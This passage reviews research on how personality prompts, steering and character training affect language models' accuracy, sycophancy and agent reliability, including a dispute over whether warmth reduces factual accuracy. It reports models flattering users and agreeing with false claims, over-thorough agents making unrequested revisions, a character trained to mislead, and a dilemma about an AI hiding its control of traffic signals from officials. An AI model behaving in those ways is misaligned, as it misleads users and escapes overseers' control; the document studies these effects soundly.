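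Short tests also leave out much of procedural reliability. A model answering a multiple-choice question has no files to change without permission and no completed work to misreport. With one answer per question and randomness turned off, the test doesn't measure consistency across runs either. Izawa and colleagues found that a model can keep its MMLU score after losing the ability to write a coherent paragraph. An agent needs that ability to write plans, messages and reports.

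These gaps could hide both harms and benefits of an exploratory trait. A more open model might be better at noticing that its approach has failed and trying another, but a test that allows only one answer would give it no credit for that.

### Personalities in the system prompt

Prompting is less precise than steering, but it works on commercial models whose internal activity outsiders can't access. In *The Alignment Floor*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested two such models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Amazon's Nova Lite. They gave each model six personality prompts, a control with no personality prompt, and two conditions that used other prompting techniques. The five tasks were solving maths problems, finding bugs, producing creative ideas, critical analysis, and correcting a user who confidently states something false. Each task had 20 examples, for a total of 1,800 runs. The table shows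 how often each model agreed with the false statement.

| Personality in the prompt | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Nova Lite |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 30% |
| Creative and curious (openness) | 15% | 45% |
| Thorough and methodical (conscientiousness) | 15% | 40% |
| Bold and enthusiastic (extraversion) | 15% | 50% |
| Warm and cooperative (agreeableness) | 15% | 35% |
| Cautious and worried (neuroticism) | 20% | 45% |
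| Sceptical | 15% | 5% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that strong alignment training gives a model like Claude an "alignment floor" that makes it safe to customize, and that a model like Nova lacks one. If so, an engaging style makes a model less truthful only when its alignment training is weak, which would support the view that the tradeoff depends on how developers train models.

The samples are too small to support firm conclusions. Each percentage in the table comes from 20 answers, so a single answer shifts it by five points, and Claude's 15% is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 38%. Nova's rise from 30% to 50% with the enthusiastic prompt is not statistically significant (p = 0.17). Zhang and colleagues reply that all five Big Five prompts made Nova more sycophantic, which would happen by chance only 3.1% of the time. But that calculation assumes the five comparisons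 are independent, when they all use the same control. If Nova happened to do unusually well on its 20 control answers, all five personalities would look harmful.

Even if the pattern is real, it isn't specific to exploratory traits. The thorough and methodical prompt also made Nova more sycophantic, and its result differs from the creative prompt's by one answer. The prompt that helped included instructions to question assumptions and look for flaws. Direct instructions about how to treat claims may matter more than personality.

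The effects on the other tasks were mostly small. The best personality improved bug finding by 15 points on both models. No personality improved their maths, because both already solved every problem without one. Nova's creative ideas were slightly worse with every personality than with none, even the one that described it as highly creative. Experiments of this kind may therefore change a model's manner without changing its inventiveness.

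Fitz, Romero and colleagues (2025), in *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models*, found a clearer drawback to one engaging trait, extraversion. They prompted five models with strings of personality adjectives, each preceded by "extremely". Prompts for high extraversion lowered accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test built around common false beliefs, by 4.6 points for GPT-4.1, 6.8 for Llama 4 and 9.4 for Llama 3. MMLU scores barely changed. The experiments on warmth in a later section also link a friendlier manner to more errors. A prompt asking GPT-4.1 to be average on all five traits raised its TruthfulQA score by 3.9 points.

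Low conscientiousness did far more damage, lowering safety test scores by 20 to 40 points and MMLU scores substantially. That result is hard to interpret because the models were told to be extremely lazy, negligent and careless, and a model that follows instructions well will then give careless answers. GPT-4.1 was the most sensitive to this prompt, perhaps because it was the best at playing the role it was given.

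Fitz and colleagues recommend system prompts that ask for high openness and high conscientiousness together, with moderate extraversion and agreeableness. They think this preserves or improves safety without reducing ability. The advice fits the steering results from Chen and colleagues, but Fitz and colleagues also mostly varied one trait at a time. They tested only two combinations, an all-average personality and a deliberately hostile one, so the mixture they recommend is an untested prediction.

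### Personalities in teams of agents

Two studies gave personalities to groups of agents working together, which is closer to real agent work than a multiple-choice test. In one, *When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?* (Keluskar, Bhattacharjee and Liu, 2026), teams of three agents wrote software, teams of five developed research ideas, and pairs bargained over the price of a product. In the main experiment, the prompt told every agent that it was very unkind, uncooperative, selfish and cold.

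In GPT-4o's coding teams, the disagreeable prompt reduced the share of remarks acknowledging a teammate's contribution from 56% to 7% and raised the share expressing disagreement from almost none to 45%, among the remarks the researchers classified. The table shows the agents' results without and with the prompt. For coding and research, the figures are the average number of milestones reached, as judged by a language model.

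| Model | Coding milestones | Research milestones | Deals agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.1 → 12.4 | 10.5 → 10.8 | 31% → 0% |
| GPT-4o | 10.9 → 9.5 | 10.5 → 3.5 | 37% → 1% |
| Grok-3 | 14.4 → 10.9 | 17.0 → 11.8 | 0% → 0% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 10.7 → 8.8 | 9.7 → 5.8 | 18% → 0% |

In coding, only Grok-3's decline was statistically significant. Keluskar and colleagues suggest that bad communication does less harm in coding because a program has to follow the rules of its language, however the agents talk to each other. Research ideas have no such check, and a bargain depends directly on someone's willingness to concede. The disagreeable agents still negotiated. GPT-4o moved away from its opening offer in 90% of runs, but it almost never accepted the other side's offer.

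The kind of task is a plausible but incomplete explanation, because Claude's teams did just as well at research with the disagreeable prompt. The coding experiment also used only five tasks, and its results were noisy. For Claude, the 95% interval for the effect ran from about three quarters of a standard deviation in one direction to nearly a full standard deviation in the other, so a considerable loss or gain could have gone undetected.

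Part of the effect also came from the unpleasant wording. When the researchers described the same trait neutrally, as being direct, candid and sceptical of consensus, GPT-4o's research teams recovered to 8.9 milestones and its bargaining agents struck deals 16% of the time. But Grok-3 and DeepSeek remained well below their usual level in research. Other studies that use lists of negative adjectives, including Fitz and colleagues', may also partly measure how models react to hostile language.

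Disagreeableness is not an exploratory trait, so the same study's other results matter more here. Making agents highly agreeable, the condition closest to a warm style, had no significant effect on coding or research. In bargaining, it raised GPT-4o's rate of agreement from 37% to 71%, but agreeing more often does not necessarily get the client a better price. Prompts for openness and conscientiousness had no significant effect on coding milestones in either direction. This is probably the closest thing to a direct test of the tradeoff in agent-like work. It found no sign of a tradeoff, but with so few tasks it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

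*Agents with Feelings?* (Ding, Zimmermann and Ahmed, 2026) studied coding teams in more detail. One agent plans a program, another writes it, and a third sees the results of public tests and decides whether to ask for changes, for up to three rounds. Hidden tests then determine whether the program works. The researchers combined high and low levels of openness, conscientiousness and extraversion with six emotional states, including a neutral one, and gave all three agents the same profile.

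The best of these profiles beat the worst by 7.1 to 11.3 percentage points, depending on the model. With 54 shared profiles, noise would produce some gap between the best and worst scores even if the profiles had no effect. The findings about behaviour are more useful. Highly conscientious teams and fearful teams both revised their code more, often unnecessarily, and used more computing effort without consistently producing better programs.

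A more conscientious model isn't necessarily more reliable. On a real project, each unnecessary revision could break working code or change something the owner wanted left alone. A model told to be extremely thorough might therefore overstep its task for reasons unrelated to playfulness or curiosity.

### The missing test with tools

No published study seems to have steered or prompted an exploratory trait and then scored the model on a long tool-use benchmark such as τ-bench. Handa and colleagues used GAIA, a benchmark for general AI assistants, but they required an answer in a single turn, used only 53 of the questions and ran each condition once. Prompting the Gemma model to be open raised its accuracy by 8 percentage points, or about four questions, and steering it towards openness lowered accuracy by the same amount. Prompting the same model towards any of the other four traits also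 raised its accuracy, by 6 to 9 points, so the gain was not specific to openness. Prompting Llama 3 for openness did not change its accuracy.

A better experiment would be fairly simple to design. Researchers could take an open model that handles tools well, steer it towards curiosity or humour at several strengths, and run each τ-bench task eight times. They could then compare pass^8, the number of unrequested changes and the accuracy of the final messages with those of the unsteered model. They would also need to steer with random vectors of the same size, because the results above suggest that almost any strong steering does some harm.

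The choice of vector could still mislead researchers. They usually extract a persona vector while the model is acting as an ordinary assistant. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* (2026) reports that the same trait, such as assertiveness, had a different internal direction when models were prompted to adopt other personas. These differences corresponded to differences in how the models behaved when steered and in how well the vectors measured the trait.

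The standing instructions in a harness may shift these directions too. If so, a curiosity vector taken from ordinary chat might barely affect a coding agent, and researchers could mistake the vector's weak effect for evidence that curiosity is harmless. They could reduce that risk by extracting the vector from the agent's own trajectories in the harness they plan to test.

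## Experiments that train a character into a model

Training changes the model's weights, so a trained trait remains without prompting or steering. Companies also use training to give their models a character, so training experiments are more relevant to the tradeoff than steering and prompting studies. But like those studies, they are limited because researchers mostly test the finished models with short questions.

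### Writing a character down and training it in

Companies keep most of the details of character training private. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, published the first open version and tried it on three small models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B. It works as follows:

1. The researchers write a constitution, which is a list of about ten statements in the first person. The one for humour includes "I am comfortable acknowledging my own imperfections humorously".
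2. A larger model, the teacher, reads the constitution in its system prompt and answers a set of questions in character. The small model, the student, answers the same questions without seeing the constitution.
3. The researchers train the student on these pairs with direct preference optimization, which makes the teacher's answers more likely and the student's original answers less likely.
4. The student then describes itself. It responds 1,000 times to each of ten prompts, such as a request for a Wikipedia-style biography, and holds 2,000 conversations with itself.
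5. The researchers fine-tune the student on these 12,000 texts.

The last two steps let the model fill in details the constitution leaves out. For example, a Llama model with a nonchalant character gave "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI" as the meaning of its name.

Maiya and colleagues trained eleven characters. Seven were humorous, sarcastic, poetic, loving, nonchalant, remorseful and sycophantic. The others were a precise mathematical character, an impulsive one that jumps to conclusions, a candid one devoted to human flourishing, and a deliberately harmful one. Several of these are about having an engaging style, and the impulsive character is a sort of caricature of an exploratory model. None is curious or inventive in a useful way, although the researchers hope the method will eventually instil curiosity.

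To measure the result, they told each model to choose one of two traits and adopt it without naming it, and another model guessed the choice from the answer. Repeating this 25,000 times gave a ranking of about 150 traits. The average correlation between the three models' rankings was 0.44 before training and 0.87 after training on the loving constitution, so the training removed much of the difference between their rankings.

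### Trained characters compared with prompted and steered ones

Maiya and colleagues then used eight different wordings to tell the models to stop role-playing and answer naturally, and tested whether a classifier could identify the character from each answer. Prompted models often went back to sounding like an ordinary assistant. Steering preserved the character well in Llama and Gemma but poorly in Qwen, and full character training preserved it best on average.

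A model acting as judge also found the trained models more coherent than steered models in 78% to 94% of comparisons. It found them more coherent than prompted models in 89% of comparisons for Llama and 93% for Qwen. For Gemma the figure was 57%, which is too close to 50% to mean much.

In another test, the original model wrote the first reply in a conversation and the trained model wrote the second. The trained model usually replied in character even though the first reply was not. This could be a drawback in an agent. If a playful manner persists despite instructions to drop it and earlier replies in another voice, a harness's system prompt may not be enough to keep it out of a coding session.

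### General ability and the value of a control

Maiya and colleagues conclude that character training has little or no effect on general ability unless the constitution is written to have such an effect. They tested only the flourishing, loving and harmful characters, on five multiple-choice benchmarks. The harmful character's scores fell on most of them, which is unsurprising because its constitution included instructions to mislead people.

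The loving character is the closest of the three to an engaging style. Its MMLU scores stayed within about two points of the original in all three models. On TruthfulQA, it lost 0.5 points in Llama, gained 2.7 in Gemma and lost 7.3 in Qwen. The drop in Qwen is too large to be chance, but warmth probably didn't cause it. The flourishing character, which is supposed to tell hard truths, lost 6.8 points in the same model. Both characters also gained more than ten points on WinoGrande, a test of common sense, so training may have changed how Qwen handles multiple-choice questions in general.

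One way to separate the effect of a character from the effect of training is to train the same model on an unrelated character. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, did this with four models of 9 to 31 billion parameters. They wanted agents that prefer a modest, reliable payment to a gamble on a much larger one, because a misaligned agent of that kind might accept payment to cooperate with humans. Their constitution specifies how cautious to be, using a formula for the value u of gaining x dollars:

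u(x) = −e^(−0.01x)

A coin flip between $100 and nothing has an average utility of −0.684, the same as a certain $38, so the agent should prefer a sure $40 to the flip. It should still prefer a 75% chance of $600 to a sure $5, so the target is moderate caution rather than refusal of all risk.

In this method, the teacher is the same model as the student but has the constitution in its prompt, and the student learns to match the teacher on open-ended questions about decisions. The best of twelve versions of the constitution raised the share of choices that fit the formula from 14% to 91% in Gemma-4-31B, but only from 19% to 39% in Qwen3.8-27B.

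Dhoot and colleagues also trained three control characters. One was neutral about risk and one sought it out. The third, unrelated to risk, was a meticulous, honest and welcoming caretaker of a mineral collection in a small town. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU, for the original models and three kinds of trained character.

| Model | Original | Risk-averse (average of 12) | Risk-seeking | Mineral collection |
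|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 83.9 | 83.6 | 82.8 | 84.0 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 81.0 | 82.5 | 82.8 | 81.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.1 | 87.1 | 86.7 | 87.2 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 91.0 | 90.5 | 90.2 | 90.0 |

The risk-averse average stayed within 1.5 percentage points of the original in every model. The controls show that the absence of a large effect was not limited to cautious characters. The risk-seeking character, whose target traits include "daring", scored within a point of the risk-averse average each time. We would expect a wider gap if an adventurous character damaged general knowledge.

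Gemma-4-12B scored 28% on the expert-knowledge test GPQA before training and at least 40% after training on any of the risk-averse constitutions. The training procedure, rather than caution, probably caused most of this gain, because the mineral-collection character, a control, scored 41.5%. Perhaps training made the model better at giving its answer in the required form.

### Side effects on other traits

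Training a character into a model can change its behaviour even when its test scores stay the same. Dhoot and colleagues found that all four models became more likely to choose an immediate reward over a later one in written scenarios that offered both. An agent with that preference might settle for a quick partial result, although the researchers did not test this.

They report the increase relative to the original models, and that comparison alone can't show that learning caution makes a model impatient. They used the control characters to answer a similar question about a measure of how strong and consistent the models' preferences were. Both Qwen models scored lower on this measure after training, but training on the control characters lowered the score at least as much, so Dhoot and colleagues attributed the fall to the training method.

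*Side Effects of Character Training*, a workshop paper at the ICML 2026 machine-learning conference, looked for such effects more systematically. The researchers took Qwen 2.5 7B models trained on the eleven constitutions from Open Character Training and scored each model on all eleven. They used *EigenBench* (2025), in which models respond to moral dilemmas without seeing the constitution, then judge which of two responses fits it better.

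The method combines these judgements into a chess-style rating. A gain of 400 points means that a model's share of the judges' overall approval has grown tenfold relative to the original model's. Training on a constitution raised the score on that constitution by an average of 156 points, or about a 2.5-fold increase in that relative share. Humour rose by 226 points, while "goodness", the candid and ethical character that Maiya and colleagues call flourishing, rose by only 15.

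Training on any of the other ten constitutions lowered the goodness score. The precise mathematical character lowered it, as did humour and poetry, so the result is not good evidence that an engaging style makes a model less candid. The paper attributes the drop to Qwen's earlier training. Its developers had already trained it to be helpful, harmless and honest, so nearly any further training moved it away from those traits. Training a character and honesty together might avoid the loss.

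The model trained to be sarcastic gained 140 points on the constitution for the harmful character, more than the 115 gained by the model trained to be harmful. Tone may explain some of this, because that constitution describes taking pleasure in people's discomfort, and a judge could easily read sarcasm that way. One dilemma is about whether an AI system should hide its growing control over traffic signals from city officials. The sarcastic model calls the idea "delightfully Orwellian", which mocks the deception rather than supporting it. When the researchers produced sarcasm with a system prompt instead, the judges treated it as a performance and the link with harm disappeared.

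*Context Awareness* suggests that the effect of sarcasm also depends on the underlying model. Earlier research found that fine-tuning a model on narrowly harmful data, such as bad medical advice, can make it behave badly in general. This study applied that kind of fine-tuning to the same eleven characters. In Qwen, all eleven reduced the rate of seriously harmful answers. Most also did so in Llama, but sarcasm made the problem much worse. In a comment on the study, one of the researchers describes Llama's worst answers as stuck in a repetitive "snark groove", while Qwen's were often hardly sarcastic at all. Humorous styles therefore shouldn't all be treated as a single trait with the same risks.

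*Side Effects of Character Training* also combined training with prompts, using the loving, sarcastic and harmful constitutions for both. Training accounted for 78.5% of the variation in scores explained by training and prompts together, and for 95% on the loving constitution. A loving prompt removed most of the sarcasm and harmfulness from models trained to have them, but other prompts did little to change a model trained to be loving. If that is also true of large commercial models, a company that trains a model to be warm may find it hard to remove the warmth with instructions.

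### Traits as adjustable add-ons

Most of these experiments leave the original weights alone and train an adapter, a small set of extra weights that adds to them. *Persona Cartography* (2026) treats adapters for the Big Five traits as dials. The researchers adapted the Open Character Training method to make ten adapters, one to raise and one to lower each trait, and tested them on models of 4 to 32 billion parameters. If W is a block of the model's original weights and A and B are the changes made by two adapters, the new weights are:

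W′ = W + aA + bB

The values of a and b set the strength of each trait. A value of 0 turns an adapter off, 2 doubles its effect on the weights, and −1 reverses it. Adapters are small because each builds its changes from two narrow blocks of numbers. A typical adapter in this study stores about 524,000 numbers for a block of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, which contains nearly 17 million. A developer could therefore keep several adapters and switch between them for different kinds of work. *Personality Vector* (2025) had already scaled Big Five traits in a similar way, using the difference between a model's weights before and after fine-tuning.

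Each adapter changed its own trait more than it changed the other traits, and stronger settings mostly produced larger changes. When the researchers made Llama 3.1 8B less conscientious and more extraverted at the same time, each trait scored close to the level its adapter would have produced alone. This suggests that extraversion and conscientiousness can change separately. However, a language model scored both traits from written answers, so the result may not apply to how carefully Llama works.

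The models kept most of their general ability at moderate adapter strengths. With adapters for all five traits attached to Llama, MMLU scores fell little until the combined strength reached about 2, and fell more at higher strengths. Larger models seemed to tolerate stronger settings.

Some of the adapters reduced known faults. Gemma 3 27B tends to express frustration when it repeatedly fails at an impossible problem, and lowering neuroticism made this less common. Raising agreeableness made Llama comply with fewer disguised harmful requests, but also made it refuse more harmless ones. Raising conscientiousness as well kept most of the benefit with few extra refusals, a combination that a developer adjusting one trait at a time would miss.

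These experiments also had a control adapter, whose constitution was written to keep all five traits unchanged. It still changed how often Llama apologized for a correct answer when a user wrongly objected, by almost as much as the high-agreeableness adapter did. So even an apparent link between agreeableness and sycophancy may come partly from the training method. Maiya and colleagues had no such control in their ability tests.

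The same researchers also looked for traits without assuming the Big Five. They had Llama answer a 72-item questionnaire after each of 2,500 long conversations and found four factors in the answers: tone, initiative, didacticism (a tendency to lecture) and epistemic caution (care not to claim too much). Tone and initiative were separate factors, which supports distinguishing an engaging style from initiative.

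An adapter that raised initiative also lowered epistemic caution, as we would expect if models with more initiative were less careful about the truth. But the adapter meant to lower initiative reduced epistemic caution too, so the drop may have come from training of any kind.

### Trained personality and reasoning

An earlier study, *BIG5-CHAT* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024), did find that models reason better with some personalities than with others. It used about 846,000 Facebook posts, whose writers had Big Five scores, to generate 100,000 short dialogues in which one speaker showed a high or low level of a trait. It then trained models on the dialogues. Models did better on reasoning tests when trained to be more conscientious, more agreeable, less extraverted or less neurotic.

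The result for extraversion fits the drop in TruthfulQA scores that Fitz and colleagues found when they prompted for that trait, and suggests that an outgoing style can hurt performance. Li and colleagues don't single out openness as helping or hurting. They point out that the pattern resembles findings about people. A simpler explanation is that a model trained to write like a careless person also answers test questions carelessly. Either way, the conscientiousness result doesn't show whether a model could be both open and conscientious, because each set of dialogues varied only one trait.

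Wang, Zhuang and Liu (2026), in *Experiences Build Characters*, tested how a model's training text affects its personality. They continued pretraining Llama 3 8B on equal amounts of different kinds of text, which produced eleven versions with names such as Literary Classicist, Health Advisor and Technical Communicator. They then tested each version on a Big Five personality questionnaire, MMLU and the harder MMLU-Pro.

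Wang and colleagues conclude that models do well if they are either very expressive or very subdued. They also report a "suppression advantage" on complex tasks, where "minimising personality traits is more robust than cultivating them". Their own figures give little support to this second finding, which would otherwise be a good reason to give agents a bland character.

The correlations with extraversion are in the opposite direction. On MMLU-Pro, more extraverted versions did better in science and technology (0.43) and in social science (0.48). The original Llama was the most extraverted and had the best average score across the seven subject groups. The Technical Communicator, the main example of a successful subdued model, scored below the original in every group. Its average was 37.2%, almost the same as the 37.3% of the much more extraverted Literary Classicist.

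None of these correlations is reliable either. With only twelve models, a correlation needs to reach about 0.58 to be statistically significant, and the 95% interval around 0.48 runs from about −0.1 to 0.8. The personality scores may also be mostly noise. Random answers on a five-point scale would average 3.0 with a standard deviation of 1.41, and the models' averages fell between 2.75 and 3.46, with standard deviations between 1.07 and 1.58.

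Even a strong correlation would not show that personality affected performance, because the additional training changed the models' knowledge as well as their questionnaire answers. The Health Advisor had the highest scores for both openness and conscientiousness and the lowest average on MMLU-Pro. Training on medical papers and Wikipedia might have made it forget other things, which could explain the low average without any effect from either trait.

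### Humour, new ideas and tools

Of the engaging traits, humour has the clearest training result. Training instilled it strongly, and its only known drawback is a lower goodness score, which every other character shared. But Maiya and colleagues did not include the humorous, poetic or impulsive models in their ability tests, so humour may have other, undetected drawbacks. The next section examines experiments in which models trained specifically for warmth made more errors.

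There is even less evidence about inventiveness. The adapters for openness change how a model writes and describes itself, but none of these studies checked whether they also make its ideas better or more varied. To find out whether inventiveness makes an agent unreliable, a developer would first have to train a model and show that it is inventive.

None of the studies measured multi-step tool use. The closest test was a set of 70 questions from Dhoot and colleagues in which the model had to commit to a choice with a single tool call, such as selecting a plan for settling a financial reserve. This set was one of five altered versions of their risk test. Averaged across four of the five, excluding one that checked for excessive caution, the best risk-averse variants of the two Qwen models made the intended choice 90% and 95% of the time. Models trained on worked answers to the original test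 did so 46% to 57% of the time.

The risk-averse models learned their caution from open-ended written questions. Some of the questions described agents, but none involved a tool call. The results suggest that a character learned in text can affect how a model uses tools, and a playful or impulsive character might do the same. Because the test involved only one tool call per question, it can't show whether such a character would also lead an agent to skip a step, edit the wrong file or misreport its work over a long task.

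## The dispute over warmth and accuracy

Researchers have tested warmth against accuracy more carefully than any other engaging trait. Two groups fine-tuned models on warm versions of ordinary chat logs, and both found that the models then gave more wrong answers. They disagree about the cause. One group attributes the errors to the warmth, while the other found that fine-tuning on the same kind of chat data without added warmth reduced accuracy about as much.

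### Five models trained to sound warmer

Ibrahim and colleagues drew 1,617 conversations from ShareGPT, a public collection of about 100,000 ChatGPT conversations that users chose to share. The sample was balanced across six kinds of exchange, including factual, creative and technical ones. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite all 3,667 replies to sound like a close, supportive friend, with instructions to leave the facts unchanged. They then fine-tuned Llama-8b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o on the rewritten replies.

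Each model answered open-ended questions before and after warmth training. The questions came from TriviaQA (general knowledge), TruthfulQA, MedQA (medical exam questions reworded as a user's own query) and a set of 125 questions about conspiracy theories and other disinformation. The original models got 4% to 35% of the questions wrong, depending on the test. Warmth training raised the error rate by 8.6 percentage points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on TriviaQA.

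The researchers also added a sentence to each question, such as an expression of sadness or a wrong guess at the answer. The table shows how many more errors the warm models made than the originals.

| Added to the question | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 |
| Any emotion | 8.9 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
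| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The abstract's range of 10 to 30 points is higher than most of these averages, so it presumably describes particular models under the worst conditions.

*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), an earlier version of the study, includes some of the warm models' answers. When asked who resigned as leader of the Scottish National Party in July 2000, the warm Mistral-Small apologized for an earlier mix-up that had never happened and told the user they were "absolutely right". It then wrongly named John Swinney, who took over when Alex Salmond resigned.

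### What the controls rule out

Ibrahim and colleagues looked for other explanations for the errors, starting with a loss of general ability. The five warm models scored about as well as the originals on MMLU and GSM8K, except for Llama-8b, which lost 8.6 points on MMLU. The warm models also refused about as many harmful requests. Broad damage is therefore unlikely to explain the errors in the other four models.

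Warm replies were also shorter, averaging 734 characters against 877, and shorter replies contained slightly more errors. But warm training still added 7.0 points to the error rate after adjusting for length, so brevity explains very little of the increase.

The most important control was a set of cold models, for which the researchers trained Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o on the same conversations but with direct, concise and emotionally neutral replies. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. They made fewer errors than the warm models throughout, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of the conditions. If the conversations themselves had caused the errors, the cold models should have got worse too.

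GPT-4o made the cold replies by removing the warmth from the warm ones. Any factual mistake introduced in the warm rewrite would probably have carried over to the cold replies, so careless rewriting is not a good explanation for the gap either. The comparison between warm and cold versions is less controlled for GPT-4o, because its cold version needed a lower learning rate to train stably.

Finally, the researchers used a system prompt to ask the same three models for warmth, without changing their weights. Accuracy fell again, by up to 14 points for Qwen-32b and 12 for Llama-70b when the user stated a false belief, although the effect was smaller and less consistent than with training. Because the weights were unchanged, knowledge lost in fine-tuning can't explain this result.

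### The reply

In October 2026, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues argued in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* that the original study lacked an essential comparison, a model trained on the same conversations with the replies left unchanged. Without it, researchers can't separate the effect of a warm tone from the effect of distribution shift, a mismatch between the text a model trains on and the tasks it is tested on.

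The mechanism is plausible. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) describes how training a model on unfamiliar facts can make it forget facts it knew, whatever the tone. Some of the control characters in the previous section also changed test scores about as much as the traits under study did.

Shi and colleagues describe earlier work as training mainly on empathetic dialogue and testing on facts. That is not quite fair to Ibrahim and colleagues, whose training conversations included many factual and technical requests. The remaining mismatch is that they trained on long, rambling chats and tested on single, self-contained questions.

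They prepared 15,870 ShareGPT conversations in three versions. One kept ChatGPT's original replies, one used warm rewrites, and one used an "adaptive" tone that was direct for factual questions, firm when correcting errors, professional for high-stakes topics and warm for emotional ones. They trained three 8-billion-parameter models on each version and tested them on 6,716 items from 11 datasets, covering maths, logic, code, truthfulness, honesty, sycophancy, factual recall, safety, counselling and medicine.

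Four of the datasets also appeared in the original study. Shi and colleagues scored one of them, the 125 disinformation prompts from the MASK benchmark, for honesty rather than accuracy. The table gives each model's average accuracy on the other three (TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and MedQA).

| Model | Before training | Original replies | Warm replies | Adaptive replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66% | 62% | 60% | 63% |
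| Qwen3 8B | 67% | 62% | 61% | 62% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 63% | 54% | 58% | 55% |

Training on the original replies lowered scores by 6.3 points on average, and training on warm replies lowered them by 5.9, so warmth did not add to the loss. On some other tests, training on the original replies did much more harm. DeepSeek's score on GSM8K fell from 82% to 55% with the original replies and to 59% with warm ones. Llama's fell from 39% to 25% with the original replies but rose to 41% with warm ones.

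Shi and colleagues then trained on a smaller set of 4,803 examples chosen to resemble the tests, again in warm and adaptive versions. The losses mostly shrank, and warm training changed accuracy on TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and MedQA by no more than 3 points in any model. The researchers conclude that training matched to the task, with an adaptive tone, improves both empathy and reliability.

Their results only partly support that conclusion. Empathy scores with the adaptive tone rose slightly in Llama and DeepSeek but fell in Qwen3. Several of the examples came from the practice portions of the test datasets, which would help any model. They also did not test a version with a plain tone, the comparison they had found missing from the original study.

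### Do the controls answer the reply?

The cold models answer much of it, and the body of the reply does not discuss them. But they don't settle the matter, because a cold reply is not a neutral one. Suppose that training on these conversations with the tone left alone changes accuracy by D points, that warm wording changes it by a further W, and that cold wording changes it by a further C. The three kinds of model then differ from their originals as follows:

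warm model: D + W

cold model: D + C

model trained on original replies: D

Ibrahim and colleagues found that D + W was about −7.4 and that D + C was between −3 and +13, but they did not measure D alone. Shi and colleagues found that D was about −6.3 and D + W about −5.9, which makes W about +0.4. If D was also −6.3 in the original study's models, then cold wording must have raised accuracy by between 3 and 19 points.

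Cold wording plausibly helps accuracy somewhat, since Llama-70b became more accurate than its original after cold training. But Qwen-32b and GPT-4o ended up about as accurate as they started, so in those models the benefit would have had to cancel the damage from training almost exactly. A simpler explanation is that training on these conversations did little harm in itself to the larger models, and that warmth caused most of the accuracy loss after warm training.

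The two studies also differ in ways that could make both right. Llama 3.1 8B is the only model they share. It has no cold version, and its loss on MMLU suggests that warm training did damage its general knowledge. Shi and colleagues also used about ten times as many conversations, twice the learning rate, and roughly 500 weight updates instead of 200. We would most expect forgetting to outweigh any effect of tone in small models with heavier training.

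The test format also matters, because a model that only has to pick a letter has little chance to soften a correction. Shi and colleagues used multiple-choice versions of TruthfulQA and MedQA, while Ibrahim and colleagues asked for free-text answers. Ibrahim and colleagues also found almost no loss of accuracy on MMLU, which is multiple choice.

The reply is weakest on users who state something false, where the original effect was among the largest. Its sycophancy test covers opinions on philosophy, politics and research rather than facts. The three models already agreed with the user on 94% to 96% of the questions before any training, so warmth could hardly have raised that rate. In *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) found the same ceiling effect when they steered Llama 2 towards warmth, although steering it away from sycophancy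 also made it much less warm.

Shi and colleagues tested emotional messages by adding sad, angry, happy or desperate sentences to 1,664 questions. On TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and MedQA, these changed the accuracy of warm models by about 2 points or less on average and had a similar effect on untrained ones, so the experiment did not reproduce the extra harm from sadness. But its warm models were the ones trained on examples resembling the tests, which had lost little accuracy to begin with.

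### Evidence for an effect of tone in the reply's own data

Some of the reply's results suggest that tone does matter. Shi and colleagues used MASK to check whether a model under pressure contradicted what it otherwise treated as true. In the experiment with matched examples, warm training lowered MASK honesty in all three models, and the adaptive tone scored better than the warm one in each.

| Model | Before training | Warm | Adaptive |
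|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50% | 27% | 42% |
| Qwen3 8B | 31% | 22% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 68% | 55% | 62% |

The user requests were identical in both versions, so the mismatch with the tests was about the same. With only 125 questions, chance could easily explain DeepSeek's 7-point gap between warm and adaptive, but not Qwen3's 29-point gap. The adaptive replies included firm corrections of mistaken users, so the models may have learned to disagree as well as to sound different. The honesty scores are also erratic. Qwen3's score doubled after training on the plain ShareGPT replies, for no obvious reason.

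Prompting a model to be warm can also lower its accuracy. When Shi and colleagues gave Llama the friend-like instructions from the original study, its accuracy fell from 74% to 58% on TruthfulQA and from 55% to 43% on MedQA. Distribution shift from training cannot explain these drops, because the model received no additional training. Yet the same instructions raised its GSM8K score from 39% to 65%, perhaps because a long, detailed prompt helped it organize its reasoning. GPT-4o-mini lost only 1 to 2 points on TruthfulQA and MedQA. The comparison prompt included an instruction to focus on accuracy that the warm prompt lacked, which may account for part of the loss.

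With a prompt that put accuracy first and allowed warmth where appropriate, GPT-4o-mini scored 85% on TruthfulQA, up from 82% with the plain prompt, and Llama scored 80%, up from 74%. Both models also scored slightly higher for empathy in counselling. These results are evidence against the idea that warmth and accuracy inherently conflict.

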